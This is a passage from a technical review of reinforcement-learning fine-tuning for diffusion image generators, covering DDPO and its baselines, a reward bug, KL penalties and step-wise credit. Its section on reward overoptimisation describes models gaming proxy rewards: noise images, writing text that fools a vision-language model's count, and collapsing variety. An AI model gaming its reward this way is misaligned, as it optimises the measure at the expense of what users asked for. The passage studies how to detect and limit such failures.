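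The exponential weights in RWR raise a similar doubt. Black and colleagues list a single inverse temperature, 0.2, for all tasks. If the code applied it to raw rewards, an image with a file 20 kB smaller than another's would get 55 times the weight, while one with an aesthetic score half a point higher would get only 1.1 times the weight. In the aesthetic task, RWR would then have been almost the same as ordinary training on the model's own unfiltered samples. The threshold version avoids this problem because it keeps the best tenth of the images for each prompt, regardless of the reward's units. It also lost to DDPO.

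The experiments support the claim that DDPO beat RWR as people used it in 2023. They are weaker evidence for Black and colleagues' broader explanation that a policy gradient over denoising steps is a better objective than any weighted bound on the likelihood. The strong results that Choi and colleagues later got from likelihood bounds also cast doubt on that explanation.

### Scoring a picture through its description

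For prompt alignment, each prompt paired one of the 45 animals with one of three activities (riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes), as in "a bear washing dishes". People would normally have to judge whether the pictures match such prompts, but Black and colleagues automated this with two existing models. They showed each picture to LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, and asked "what is happening in this image?" They then used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare LLaVA's answer with the prompt.

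BERTScore represents every word (strictly, every token) by a vector that depends on its context. The version used here, recall, looks up the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities:

$$r(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\;\max_{j \in d(x_0)}\;\cos(u_i, v_j).$$

Here $d(x_0)$ is the description of the image, $|c|$ is the number of words in the prompt, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors of a word in the prompt and a word in the description. If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and the description is "a dolphin jumping out of the water", "dolphin" has a near-perfect match, but "bike" doesn't. Extra details don't lower the score, so a description of a dolphin riding a bike past a church would still score well. This is sensible, because the prompt doesn't specify a background.

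During training, pictures generated from the same prompt and the same starting noise became much more faithful to the prompt. The average BERTScore also rose, though less strikingly. Black and colleagues point out that a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in relevance, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. The visible improvement in the samples is more persuasive than the rise in the score. Neither shows how often a person would say that a picture matches its prompt, which is what a user would most like to know.

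### Prompts that never worked at first

The original model had a success rate of zero on some of the training prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike". It isn't obvious how DDPO could improve these results, because a policy gradient can only reinforce what the sampler already produces. If every dolphin picture fails and gets the same reward, that reward equals the average for the prompt, so each picture's advantage is zero.

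The successes came from other prompts. With 135 combinations of animal and activity and 256 images per iteration, any one prompt comes up about twice, but each activity comes up about 85 times. When a picture of a dog or a bear on a bike gets a high reward, the update changes weights that the network also uses for the dolphin prompt, including those that process the words "riding a bike". Eventually some dolphin pictures partly succeed, and from then on the differences in reward among them also help train the model.

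Black and colleagues say the dolphin prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone. This is plausible, but BERTScore gives partial credit. A dolphin next to a bike probably scores higher than a dolphin in the sea, even though neither picture matches the prompt, so the prompt may have provided a weak training signal from the start. A run on that one prompt would show how much of the improvement depended on the others.

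A training set should therefore combine hard prompts with easier ones that share their difficult part. The same mechanism would help much less with "a dolphin riding a bike" and "a teapot under a bridge", which don't share one.

### The drift towards cartoons

Nearly all the images in the alignment task became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward didn't ask for any style. Black and colleagues suspect that this comes from Stable Diffusion's original training data, where photographs of bears washing dishes are extremely rare, but a picture of one might well appear in a children's book. If so, the model can produce the scene most easily from what it learned from illustrations, which also brings in their style.

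The reward may also have favoured cartoons. It only counts details that LLaVA can detect, and a drawing with clear outlines and a plain background may be easier to describe correctly than a photorealistic image of the same scene. In that case, DDPO would push the model towards cartoons even if it could draw both styles equally well.

These explanations predict different things. If the training data are responsible, the drift should be weak for scenes that people often photograph, such as a dog on a sofa. If LLaVA is responsible, the drift should appear in those scenes too, and a successful cartoon should score higher than an equally successful photograph. Replacing LLaVA with a better describer would fix a bias in the reward, but it wouldn't add the missing photographs of bears to the training data.

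### New animals, objects and activities

Black and colleagues tested whether the changes extended beyond the training prompts. They took the model trained for aesthetic quality on 45 animals and measured its average reward on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster, a chair and a coffee cup. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

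Good generalisation is less surprising for this reward because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, and the images that people rated highest in its training data were mostly artwork. A model can therefore raise its score by drawing everything in an artistic style, which works almost as well for a toaster as for a wolf. This is a drawback for a user who wants an ordinary photograph of a toaster.

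Clark and colleagues trained a model on the same 45 animals using reward gradients instead of reinforcement learning, and a different reward, HPSv2. The style it learned also carried over to other subjects, so this transfer isn't specific to reinforcement learning. The more likely cause is that all prompts share one network, which makes it hard to confine a change in style to the animals it was learned on.

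The alignment task is a harder test, because the right picture depends on the prompt. The evidence here is a set of sample images, and it is encouraging. The trained model could draw "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam", although the training prompts included washing dishes but not capybaras, and ducks but not taking exams. Black and colleagues compare this to language models that improve in other languages after fine-tuning almost entirely in English, and say that the transfer is hard to explain in both cases.

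### Universal guidance and DPOK

RWR was a natural baseline but not a very strong one, and the paper also compares DDPO with two other methods.

Universal guidance, which Arpit Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the model's weights alone. While the sampler generates an image, it uses the gradient of some existing network, in this case the aesthetic predictor, to steer each step towards a higher score. On the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic scores were:

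| Method | Aesthetic score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.95 | – |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.19 |
| DDPO after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 | 0.68 |

DDPO gained more than three times as much without using the predictor's gradient. Universal guidance needs no training but adds computation to every image, whereas DDPO needs 20,000 queries in advance and then generates images at the normal speed. Guidance is therefore the better choice for a dozen wolf images, and DDPO for a hundred thousand. The comparison covers only one prompt and one reward, and another user might tune guidance's settings better. Clark and colleagues point out that guidance may also have to rely on blurry one-step predictions, a problem ReFL also has when it stops sampling too early.

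The comparison with DPOK, the other policy-gradient method from May 2023, covers four prompts. In a later review of both methods, Deng credits DDPO with better performance. The experiment made the methods more alike by using LoRA for both, but only DPOK had a KL penalty. DPOK also estimates the expected reward with a learned value function, while DDPO uses a running average for each prompt.

A method that penalises changes to the model should be expected to reach a lower reward than one that doesn't. Showing which method optimises better would require comparing their rewards at the same KL divergence from the original model, or with no penalty in either. Four prompts are also too few to show which method works better on a long list of prompts, which is where the designs differed most, since DPOK mostly trained one model per prompt.

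### The faulty aesthetic reward

Some of the aesthetic results in the original paper are wrong. In July 2023, seashell123, a user of Black's public code, tried to repeat the aesthetic experiment on a single GPU and noticed two discrepancies (*reproducing the aesthetic experiment*, 2023). The reward started at about 5.5, above the 5.1 where the paper's curve ended. The paper also described the trained model's pictures as "stylized line drawings", but none appeared in this user's run or in the reference results that came with the code.

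In the third version of the paper, Black and colleagues acknowledge a bug in the aesthetic reward, which put the scores on a slightly wrong scale and changed the style of the images. They replaced the sample images with ones from the corrected reward and changed the text to refer to "stylized artwork". They didn't rerun the comparison with RWR or the test of how often RWR should generate new images. They argue that the ranking should still hold because every method trained on the same faulty reward.

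Clark and colleagues describe the original results as coming from "a buggy implementation". The bug was in the function that scored the images, and DDPO's policy gradient, clipping and sampler were unaffected. The results on file size and prompt alignment don't involve the aesthetic predictor.

A wrong scale alone can't explain why the style of the pictures changed, though, because per-prompt normalisation cancels the scale. The faulty reward must also have ranked some images differently. The old curves therefore show how well each method maximised a somewhat different measure of beauty, which is still a fair comparison of the optimisers.

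The bug may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the exponential version of RWR. That version's weights depend on the size of the differences between rewards, so an error in scale acts like a different inverse temperature. The threshold version uses only the order of the images, so an error in scale doesn't affect it. The bug probably didn't change the ranking of the methods, because the threshold version did about as well as the exponential version and DDPO also won on both file-size tasks.

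The final version, from January 2024, added the comparisons with universal guidance and DPOK. The scores for "wolf" almost certainly use the corrected reward, because the original model's score of 5.95 is higher than any point on the faulty curve, which reaches 5.1.

| Result | How to cite it |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic curves for DDPO and RWR | for the ranking of the methods only, never for the scores |
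| DDPO on 45 animals | 7.4 after 50,000 queries, from the rerun that Black supplied to Clark and colleagues |
| DDPO on "wolf" | 6.63 after 20,000 queries |
| File size and prompt alignment | as published |

The correction doesn't list the curves for new animals and objects among the affected results, but its assurance about the fixed reward covers only the qualitative results, so it is unclear whether the scores in those curves still hold. It is safer to cite the ordering, with new animals ahead of objects, than any particular score. The rerun's 7.4 and the starting value of 5.5 that seashell123 saw suggest a gain of nearly two points on the ten-point scale, much more than the original curve suggests.

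### One model and a few dozen animals

All these results come from one base model and from prompts about animals. Black and colleagues wanted to show that a policy gradient can change a large image generator using only the value of a reward, and one model is enough to show that this is possible. The rewards included a file-size counter, a linear model of human taste and a pair of language models. These have little in common, so the results are unlikely to come from a lucky fit between the method and one particular reward.

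Claims about speed or rank are less secure. DDPO's learning speed depends on how often the base model already produces good images. A newer model that could draw a dolphin on a bike one time in ten would start with a training signal that Stable Diffusion 1.4 lacked. The ranking of DDPO and RWR could also depend on the settings, which were the same for every task.

The prompts leave out most of what people ask image generators for. Each prompt in the sets of 398 and 45 animal names gives only a single subject, and the alignment prompts add only one of three activities. None of these tasks requires the model to keep two subjects apart, put the right colour on the right object or write legible words. Averages over such similar prompts are also easier to estimate, and improvements on one prompt help the others, as with the dolphin. Black and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range and suggest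 using language models to write more varied questions for the vision-language model. Later in 2023, Clark and colleagues judged that nobody had yet scaled up reinforcement learning to improve an image model's style generally, across diverse prompts.

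## Detecting and limiting reward overoptimisation

In a DDPO run, the reward can keep rising after the images have stopped improving, because the reward curve shows only what the reward function measures. This problem is called reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Black and colleagues left it for future work, but an appendix to their paper shows two runs in which it occurred.

### Three failures

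In the incompressibility task, the model first added sharp edges and fine texture to its animals, which made the JPEG files larger. With more training, the animals disappeared and only high-frequency noise remained. The reward was an exact measure of file size and did not depend on whether the image showed an animal. Noise is about the hardest thing for JPEG to compress, so the run was close to the true maximum of its reward.

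The counting task used prompts that asked for a certain number of animals and based the reward on LLaVA's description of the image. One resulting image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which writing inside a picture changes how a model interprets it. A rough version of the word "six" changed the description and was apparently easier for Stable Diffusion to produce than six turtles.

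In an aesthetic training run that continued for 250 epochs, the model eventually produced similar images for every prompt. The average reward doesn't reveal this failure, because the LAION predictor scores each image separately and without its prompt. A set of 256 nearly identical images gets the same average score as 256 different images of equal appeal.

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) showed this loss of variety in a model of celebrity faces. They generated 1,000 images before and after DDPO training, using the same random seeds, and mapped them by their CLIP representations. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new images clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring image.

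| Run | What the reward measured | What it missed | A check that would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility | file size | whether the image shows anything | agreement with the prompt |
| Counting | words in an automatic description | the number of animals | a count by an object detector or a person |
| Aesthetic quality | the appeal of single images | the prompt, and variety | diversity within and between prompts |

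### Checks during training

The easiest check is to score the images with a second reward that isn't used in training. In their comparison with DPOK, Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts with ImageReward and also tracked the LAION aesthetic score. Within 25,000 reward queries, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall. They read this as the start of overoptimisation, though not a severe case. The images at 20,000 queries still looked good.

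A fall like this is a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that the model is getting worse. Each score is an average over 50 images. In the same paper's experiment with the prompt "wolf", averages over that many images had standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, so a drop of less than about 0.1 between two checkpoints could easily be chance. A real drop may also reflect a trade-off, because a picture of four wolves can be less attractive than a portrait of one. If the later images contain the right number of well-formed wolves, the lower score may be acceptable in exchange for following the prompt, but if the colours are garish or the wolves share legs, training has gone on too long.

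The second reward can also share the first one's blind spots. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing a visible defect, such as a distorted object. They then recorded which image each reward preferred:

| Reward | Clean image | Tie | Defective image |
|---|---|---|---|
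| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Human Preference Score (HPS) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |

The aesthetic predictor scored the defective image above the clean one more often than the reverse. A steady aesthetic score is therefore no evidence that each wolf has four legs, though the predictor can help to detect dull or oversaturated pictures. The detector usually gave both images the same score, because it still detects a badly drawn chair as a chair.

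To measure diversity within a prompt, one generates several images from different seeds, computes a vector $e_i$ for each with a general image-recognition network, and averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}\right).$$

Measured diversity means little unless it is compared with the original model's diversity on the same prompts and seeds, because pictures of "a red circle" are naturally more alike than pictures of "a city". Some loss of diversity is expected when training removes images that ignored the prompt. Higher diversity isn't always good, since broken images can differ from one another in many ways.

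Prompt agreement needs a separate check when the reward ignores the prompt. One simple test is to score every image against its own prompt and the other prompts in the list. If the images match the wrong prompts about as well as the right one, the model has stopped using the prompt. In the counting task, this test shouldn't rely on another vision-language model that reads words written in the images.

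Even with these metrics, someone still needs to look at images from saved checkpoints. The comparison is fairest when every checkpoint uses the same prompts and seeds and the viewers don't know which checkpoint made which images. Fan and colleagues used a similar procedure to compare DPOK with supervised fine-tuning. Eight raters saw anonymous sets of four images generated from the same seeds. They chose the better set separately for quality and for agreement with the prompt, which helps reveal when a model makes attractive images that don't match the prompt.

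### DPOK's penalty for leaving the original model

DDPO has no term that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Clipping isn't a substitute, because it compares the model only with its version at the start of the current iteration, and small changes can add up to a large one over 195 iterations. Some later papers add such a term to DDPO. For example, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does so with a KL coefficient in a small demonstration.

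DPOK does include a KL penalty. Ideally it would penalise the divergence between the new and old distributions of finished images, but the probability of a finished image is intractable. Fan and colleagues penalise the divergence between trajectories instead, which is never smaller. One way to see why is to split a trajectory's probability into the probability of its image and the probability of the route, given the image:

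$$p(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_0 \mid c)\; p(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence splits in the same way:

$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big)}_{\text{trajectories}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0)\big)}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big)\Big]}_{\text{routes to the same image}}.$$

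Here $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the original model, and every distribution also depends on the prompt. A KL divergence can't be negative, so dropping the last term leaves a lower bound on the trajectory divergence. Keeping the distribution of trajectories close to the original therefore keeps the distribution of images close too.

The trajectory divergence is easy to compute because both models start from the same noise distribution and then take Gaussian steps. The starting noise cancels, and the rest is a sum over steps:

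$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \mu_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

Suppose training raises $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier two-step sampler. The trajectory divergence is 0.032 and the image divergence is 0.021, so a penalty based on the trajectory divergence overstates the change in the finished images by about 50%.

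DPOK maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the noise schedule. The reward part uses the same policy gradient as DDPO. For the penalty, DPOK runs both networks on each stored $x_t$ and differentiates the squared difference between their means. This omits part of the exact gradient, because changing the parameters also changes which $x_t$ the sampler visits. In the two-step example, the missing part is about 4% of the gradient. It grows with the square of the distance between the models, while the part DPOK keeps grows linearly, so the omission matters little while the models are close.

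For single prompts, Fan and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.01$. Taken at face value, these weights mean that one extra point of ImageReward offsets a trajectory divergence of 1,000. If this divergence is spread evenly over 50 steps, the mean at each step can move by about 5% of the typical length of the noise vector that the sampler adds. DPOK made 10,000 updates from 20,000 images, whereas DDPO would make about 310 from the same number.

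Training on the prompt "a green colored rabbit" without the penalty produced some images with oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, the model achieved both a high ImageReward score and a high aesthetic score. This is encouraging, but the test used one prompt, and each score is an average over 50 images.

DPOK's larger runs used a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.001$, and a learned value function. This function predicts the final reward from a partly denoised image and serves as the baseline for the advantage. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators, the ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 after training, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. Those runs don't show how much of the stability came from the penalty, because there was no matching run without it.

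The penalty can also bias the result, because training can't change the distribution of the starting noise. Write $\lambda = \beta/\alpha$. The usual aim of a KL penalty is the original image distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\lambda)$. With a penalty on trajectories, the best attainable distribution for each starting noise $x_T$ is instead

$$p^*(x_0 \mid x_T, c) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x_0 \mid x_T, c)\,\exp\big(r(x_0, c)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x_T, c)},$$

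where $Z(x_T, c)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over the images that the original model makes from that noise. The logarithm of $Z$ acts as a value function for the starting noise, so the resulting error is known as initial-value-function bias. Dividing by a separate $Z$ for each noise removes the advantage that promising starting points should have.

Suppose there are only two starting noises, equally common. The original model draws a plain cat 90% of the time from one and 10% of the time from the other, so half of all its cats are plain. If the reward triples the weight of plain cats, reweighting the image distribution directly gives 75% plain cats. Reweighting separately for each noise gives 96% and 25%, which average to only 61%.

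The bias disappears if the image doesn't depend on the starting noise. An accurate sampler that adds full noise at every step nearly meets this condition, because it reverses the forward process, which leaves almost no trace of the image in $x_T$. DPOK kept the standard sampler noise, so the bias in its experiments was probably small. The bias can be larger in samplers that add less noise.

### Penalty or early stopping?

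Black and colleagues doubted that a KL penalty was worth adding. They cited 2022 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which suggest that the penalty may do no more than early stopping. If so, a model trained with the penalty changes in the same way but more slowly, and a shorter run without it would produce an equally good model. They therefore chose the checkpoints for their sample images by eye.

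Stopping early is easy but has limits. In the ImageReward run, the wolf images deteriorated within 25,000 queries, but no such decline was reported for the other three prompts, although the same model was used for all four. No single stopping point was ideal for every prompt, and with hundreds of prompts the choice becomes a compromise. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic objection that stopping before collapse doesn't remove the cause of reward hacking. If writing "six" in the image is easier from the start than drawing six turtles, there may be no earlier checkpoint that produces the right number of turtles.

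Comparing models at the same training reward, rather than after the same number of updates, tests whether a penalty does more than slow training. If the penalised model then scores higher on an independent measure, the penalty has changed the course of training as well as its speed.

Some results from He and colleagues come close to this test. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's object test with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that doesn't need step probabilities. They used HPSv3, a newer human preference model, as an independent measure.

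| Model | Updates | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

At similar GenEval scores, the penalised model scored far higher on HPSv3, which suggests that the penalty did more than slow training down. A checkpoint from when the run without a penalty first passed 0.90 would make the comparison stronger. The penalty also did not preserve variety here, since diversity fell by more than a third even in the run that stopped after 400 updates.

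### Repairing the reward

Overoptimisation depends on the reward as well as the algorithm. Hong and colleagues studied the reward's effect by training Janus-Pro with commonly used rewards. Janus-Pro builds an image token by token instead of denoising it, so their results are more informative about the rewards than about DDPO. They trained the model for about 3,000 steps with each of four reward set-ups: HPS alone, Grounding DINO alone, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

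The models mostly improved on measures close to their own reward. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but reduced agreement with the prompt, and the run's scores collapsed shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the prompt judge produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects and lowered aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but colours were still oversaturated. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared in every set-up.

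This would be expected if the rewards fail to penalise the same defects. Adding two rewards helps when each penalises failures that the other misses, but if neither penalises a defect such as a third leg, their sum won't either.

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to address this weakness. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic defects. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using only about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, more than any of the other rewards did.

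They added it to the training rewards and had GPT-4o judge the images on a test called WISE:

| Janus-Pro model and training reward | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
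| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

On the 7B model, HPS training improved aesthetics but pushed realism and agreement with the prompt below their original levels, a clear case of overoptimisation. On the 1B model, it improved all three. A weak model may have so much room for improvement that a flawed reward still helps it overall. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism at both sizes but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality. GPT-4o's judgement is also a proxy, though, and a longer run could still produce flawed images that ArtifactReward scores highly too.

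### Penalising fewer images

A KL penalty applies to every image, including those that really are better. He and colleagues measured how much this limits improvement on a counting task. They trained models on prompts with one to nine objects and tested them on ten, which the original model almost never managed. Accuracy rose to 28% without a penalty, but only to 9% with a strong one.

Their method, GARDO, therefore applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It compares the training reward with two others, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus their average of 0.35, or 0.60. At first, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest scores, and GARDO adjusts this share during training.

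GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model at least every 100 updates, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold training back. To preserve variety, it generates 24 images per prompt and multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. A good image that looks unlike the others gets more credit than a near-duplicate. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the model isn't rewarded for strangeness alone.

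The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GRPO, a policy-gradient method that computes advantages within a group of images for the same prompt. After 2,000 updates on GenEval, the results were:

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 15.91 |
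| KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of its decline elsewhere. Dropping the division by the standard deviation helped only slightly.

Some of the measures in the table aren't fully independent of training. GARDO uses the aesthetic predictor to decide which images to penalise, and it computes the diversity factor with the same image-recognition network that is later used to measure diversity. HPSv3 is the better test because it wasn't used in training, and GARDO scored lower on it than both the original model and the ordinary KL penalty.

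Longer training also weakened the protection. In a separate text-rendering task, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 updates to 0.96 after 1,400, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. Because GARDO updates its reference model during training, the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the trained model can move from the original. With DiffusionNFT, GARDO's diversity was only 14.57, a third below the original model's.

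Barceló and colleagues preserve variety by limiting which denoising steps DDPO trains. They found that changes to the early, noisy steps affect the finished image most, and they attribute the loss of diversity to overoptimising those steps. Their method, hierarchical reward fine-tuning, takes a finished image, adds noise up to an intermediate step and denoises it several times from there. DDPO then trains only on the steps after that point, so the broad features of the image mostly survive. They report that this preserves diversity better than ordinary DDPO without lowering the average reward. The method suits rewards that depend on texture or finish. It would be much less useful for the prompt "four wolves in the park" if the original image has three, because the number of wolves is usually settled before the late steps.

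## Credit across denoising steps and the noise in the sampler

Early denoising steps tend to settle an image's layout and late ones its detail, so training only the late steps can preserve the image's broad features. Ordinary DDPO multiplies the gradients of all 50 steps by the same advantage, so if a picture has four well-placed wolves with smeared fur, the steps that placed the wolves get the same credit as the steps that smeared the fur.

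Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why layout comes first. Natural images have most of their energy in broad patterns, such as a light sky over dark ground, and little in fine ones, such as fur. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every scale. If a noisy image consists of a share $1-t$ of image and a share $t$ of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pattern with spatial frequency $k$ is

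$$\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2 \frac{1}{k^{a}},$$

where $a$ describes how quickly energy falls with frequency. With $a = 2$, a pattern of frequency 1 becomes as strong as the noise at $t = 0.5$, halfway through sampling. A pattern ten times as fine does so only at $t = 0.09$.

Giving each step its own credit requires knowing $V(x_t, c)$, the average final reward of the images that the sampler would make from $x_t$. The credit for a step is $V(x_{t-1}, c) - V(x_t, c)$. Suppose $V$ starts at 5, a bad early step lowers it to 4, and a good later step raises it to 7, which is also the final reward. The credits for these two steps are −1 and +3. If the average reward for the prompt is 5, DDPO gives both steps +2 (before dividing by the standard deviation).

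Crediting every denoising step with the final image's reward doesn't bias the policy gradient, because over many trajectories bad early steps lead to worse images more often than good ones do. But each step's estimate also varies with the random noise sampled at all the other steps, so DDPO needs more images to average that noise out.

### Unequal weights from the noise schedule

Even with equal advantages, the steps don't contribute equally to the update. Write the sampled step as $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is standard normal noise. The network affects the mean only through its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$, so the Gaussian gradient from the derivation of DDPO becomes

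$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\,w_t \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} z_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{C_t}{\sigma_t},$$

$$C_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}} \;-\; \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

$C_t$ is the distance the mean moves when the noise prediction changes by one unit. The noise $z_t$ has the same typical size at every step, so $w_t$ determines how much each step counts. *PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) derives this weight for the log importance ratio, where it plays the same role.

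With the standard amount of sampler noise, the expression simplifies to

$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{t-1}}{\mathrm{SNR}_t} - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The weight therefore depends only on the proportion by which a step raises the signal-to-noise ratio. The reward plays no part in it. For the 1,000-level noise schedule of 2020, sampled in 50 equal steps, the formula gives:

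| Step between noise levels | Weight $w_t$ |
|---|---|
| 1000 → 980 | 0.70 |
| 500 → 480 | 0.49 |
| 100 → 80 | 0.75 |
| 40 → 20 | 1.55 |

The step from level 40 has three times the weight of the step from level 500, although the image is nearly finished by level 40. The standard formula adds no noise in the last step, from level 20 to level 0, so the weight is infinite and programs have to handle that step separately. Lee and Ye report that the weights in their DDPO set-up span orders of magnitude.

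The weights also affect clipping. A change in the noise prediction shifts the log-ratio in proportion to $w_t$, so steps with larger weights leave the clip range first and drop out of the update more often.

Lee and Ye call the weights an artefact of the sampler's mathematics rather than a deliberate assignment of credit. They are right, but the weights are part of the exact policy gradient for that sampler, so deleting them would introduce a bias. The case for changing them has to rest on noise, clipping, and whether training improves.

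### PCPO

One of the two changes that proportionate credit policy optimisation (PCPO) makes to DDPO is to use the logarithm of the importance ratio in the loss instead of the ratio itself, which avoids a rounding error. Every ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update of an iteration, but Lee and Ye typically measured averages of 0.99997 to 0.99998. With a clip range of 0.0001, this error uses up 20% to 30% of the permitted change in the ratio.

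PCPO also gives every step the same weight. Lee and Ye choose a constant $w^*$, solve $C_t/\sigma_t = w^*$ for the noise level $\sigma_t$ at each step, and rescale the weights so their average matches the original average. In principle this keeps the gradient exact, because the weights are equal for the new sampler and a constant factor doesn't change the gradient's direction.

The formula makes it hard to see how the weights could be made equal in practice. The standard noise level already gives each step its smallest possible weight, so a common weight must be at least as large as the largest of these minimums. Lee and Ye set $w^* = 4.5$ before rescaling. On the schedule in the table, the noise in the step from level 500 would then have to fall from 0.42 to 0.02, yet they describe their new noise levels as close to the original ones. If the sampler changed that little, the equal weights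 come mostly from the loss, and the update is no longer the exact gradient for the sampler in use. PCPO may still train faster, but for a different reason from the one they give.

Lee and Ye tested PCPO against their replication of DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the original 45 animals with the aesthetic reward and the 135 combinations of animal and activity with BERTScore, replacing LLaVA with a newer vision-language model. Both methods used LoRA, 50 denoising steps and two updates per epoch.

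| Reward | Images per epoch | Target score | Epochs, DDPO | Epochs, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 256 | 6.90 | 260 | 131 |
| Aesthetic | 512 | 6.90 | 147 | 118 |
| BERTScore | 288 | 0.49 | 90 | 112 |
| BERTScore | 288 | 0.52 | 246 | 198 |
| BERTScore | 576 | 0.52 | 191 | 146 |

PCPO reached the highest target sooner than DDPO in every setting, and its epochs take no longer. The advantage was largest for the aesthetic reward with small batches, where PCPO needed about 34,000 images and DDPO about 67,000. In the smaller BERTScore run, PCPO was slower at first and overtook DDPO only near the end. Lee and Ye warn that the speed-ups are noisy because each run draws its own prompts and seeds.

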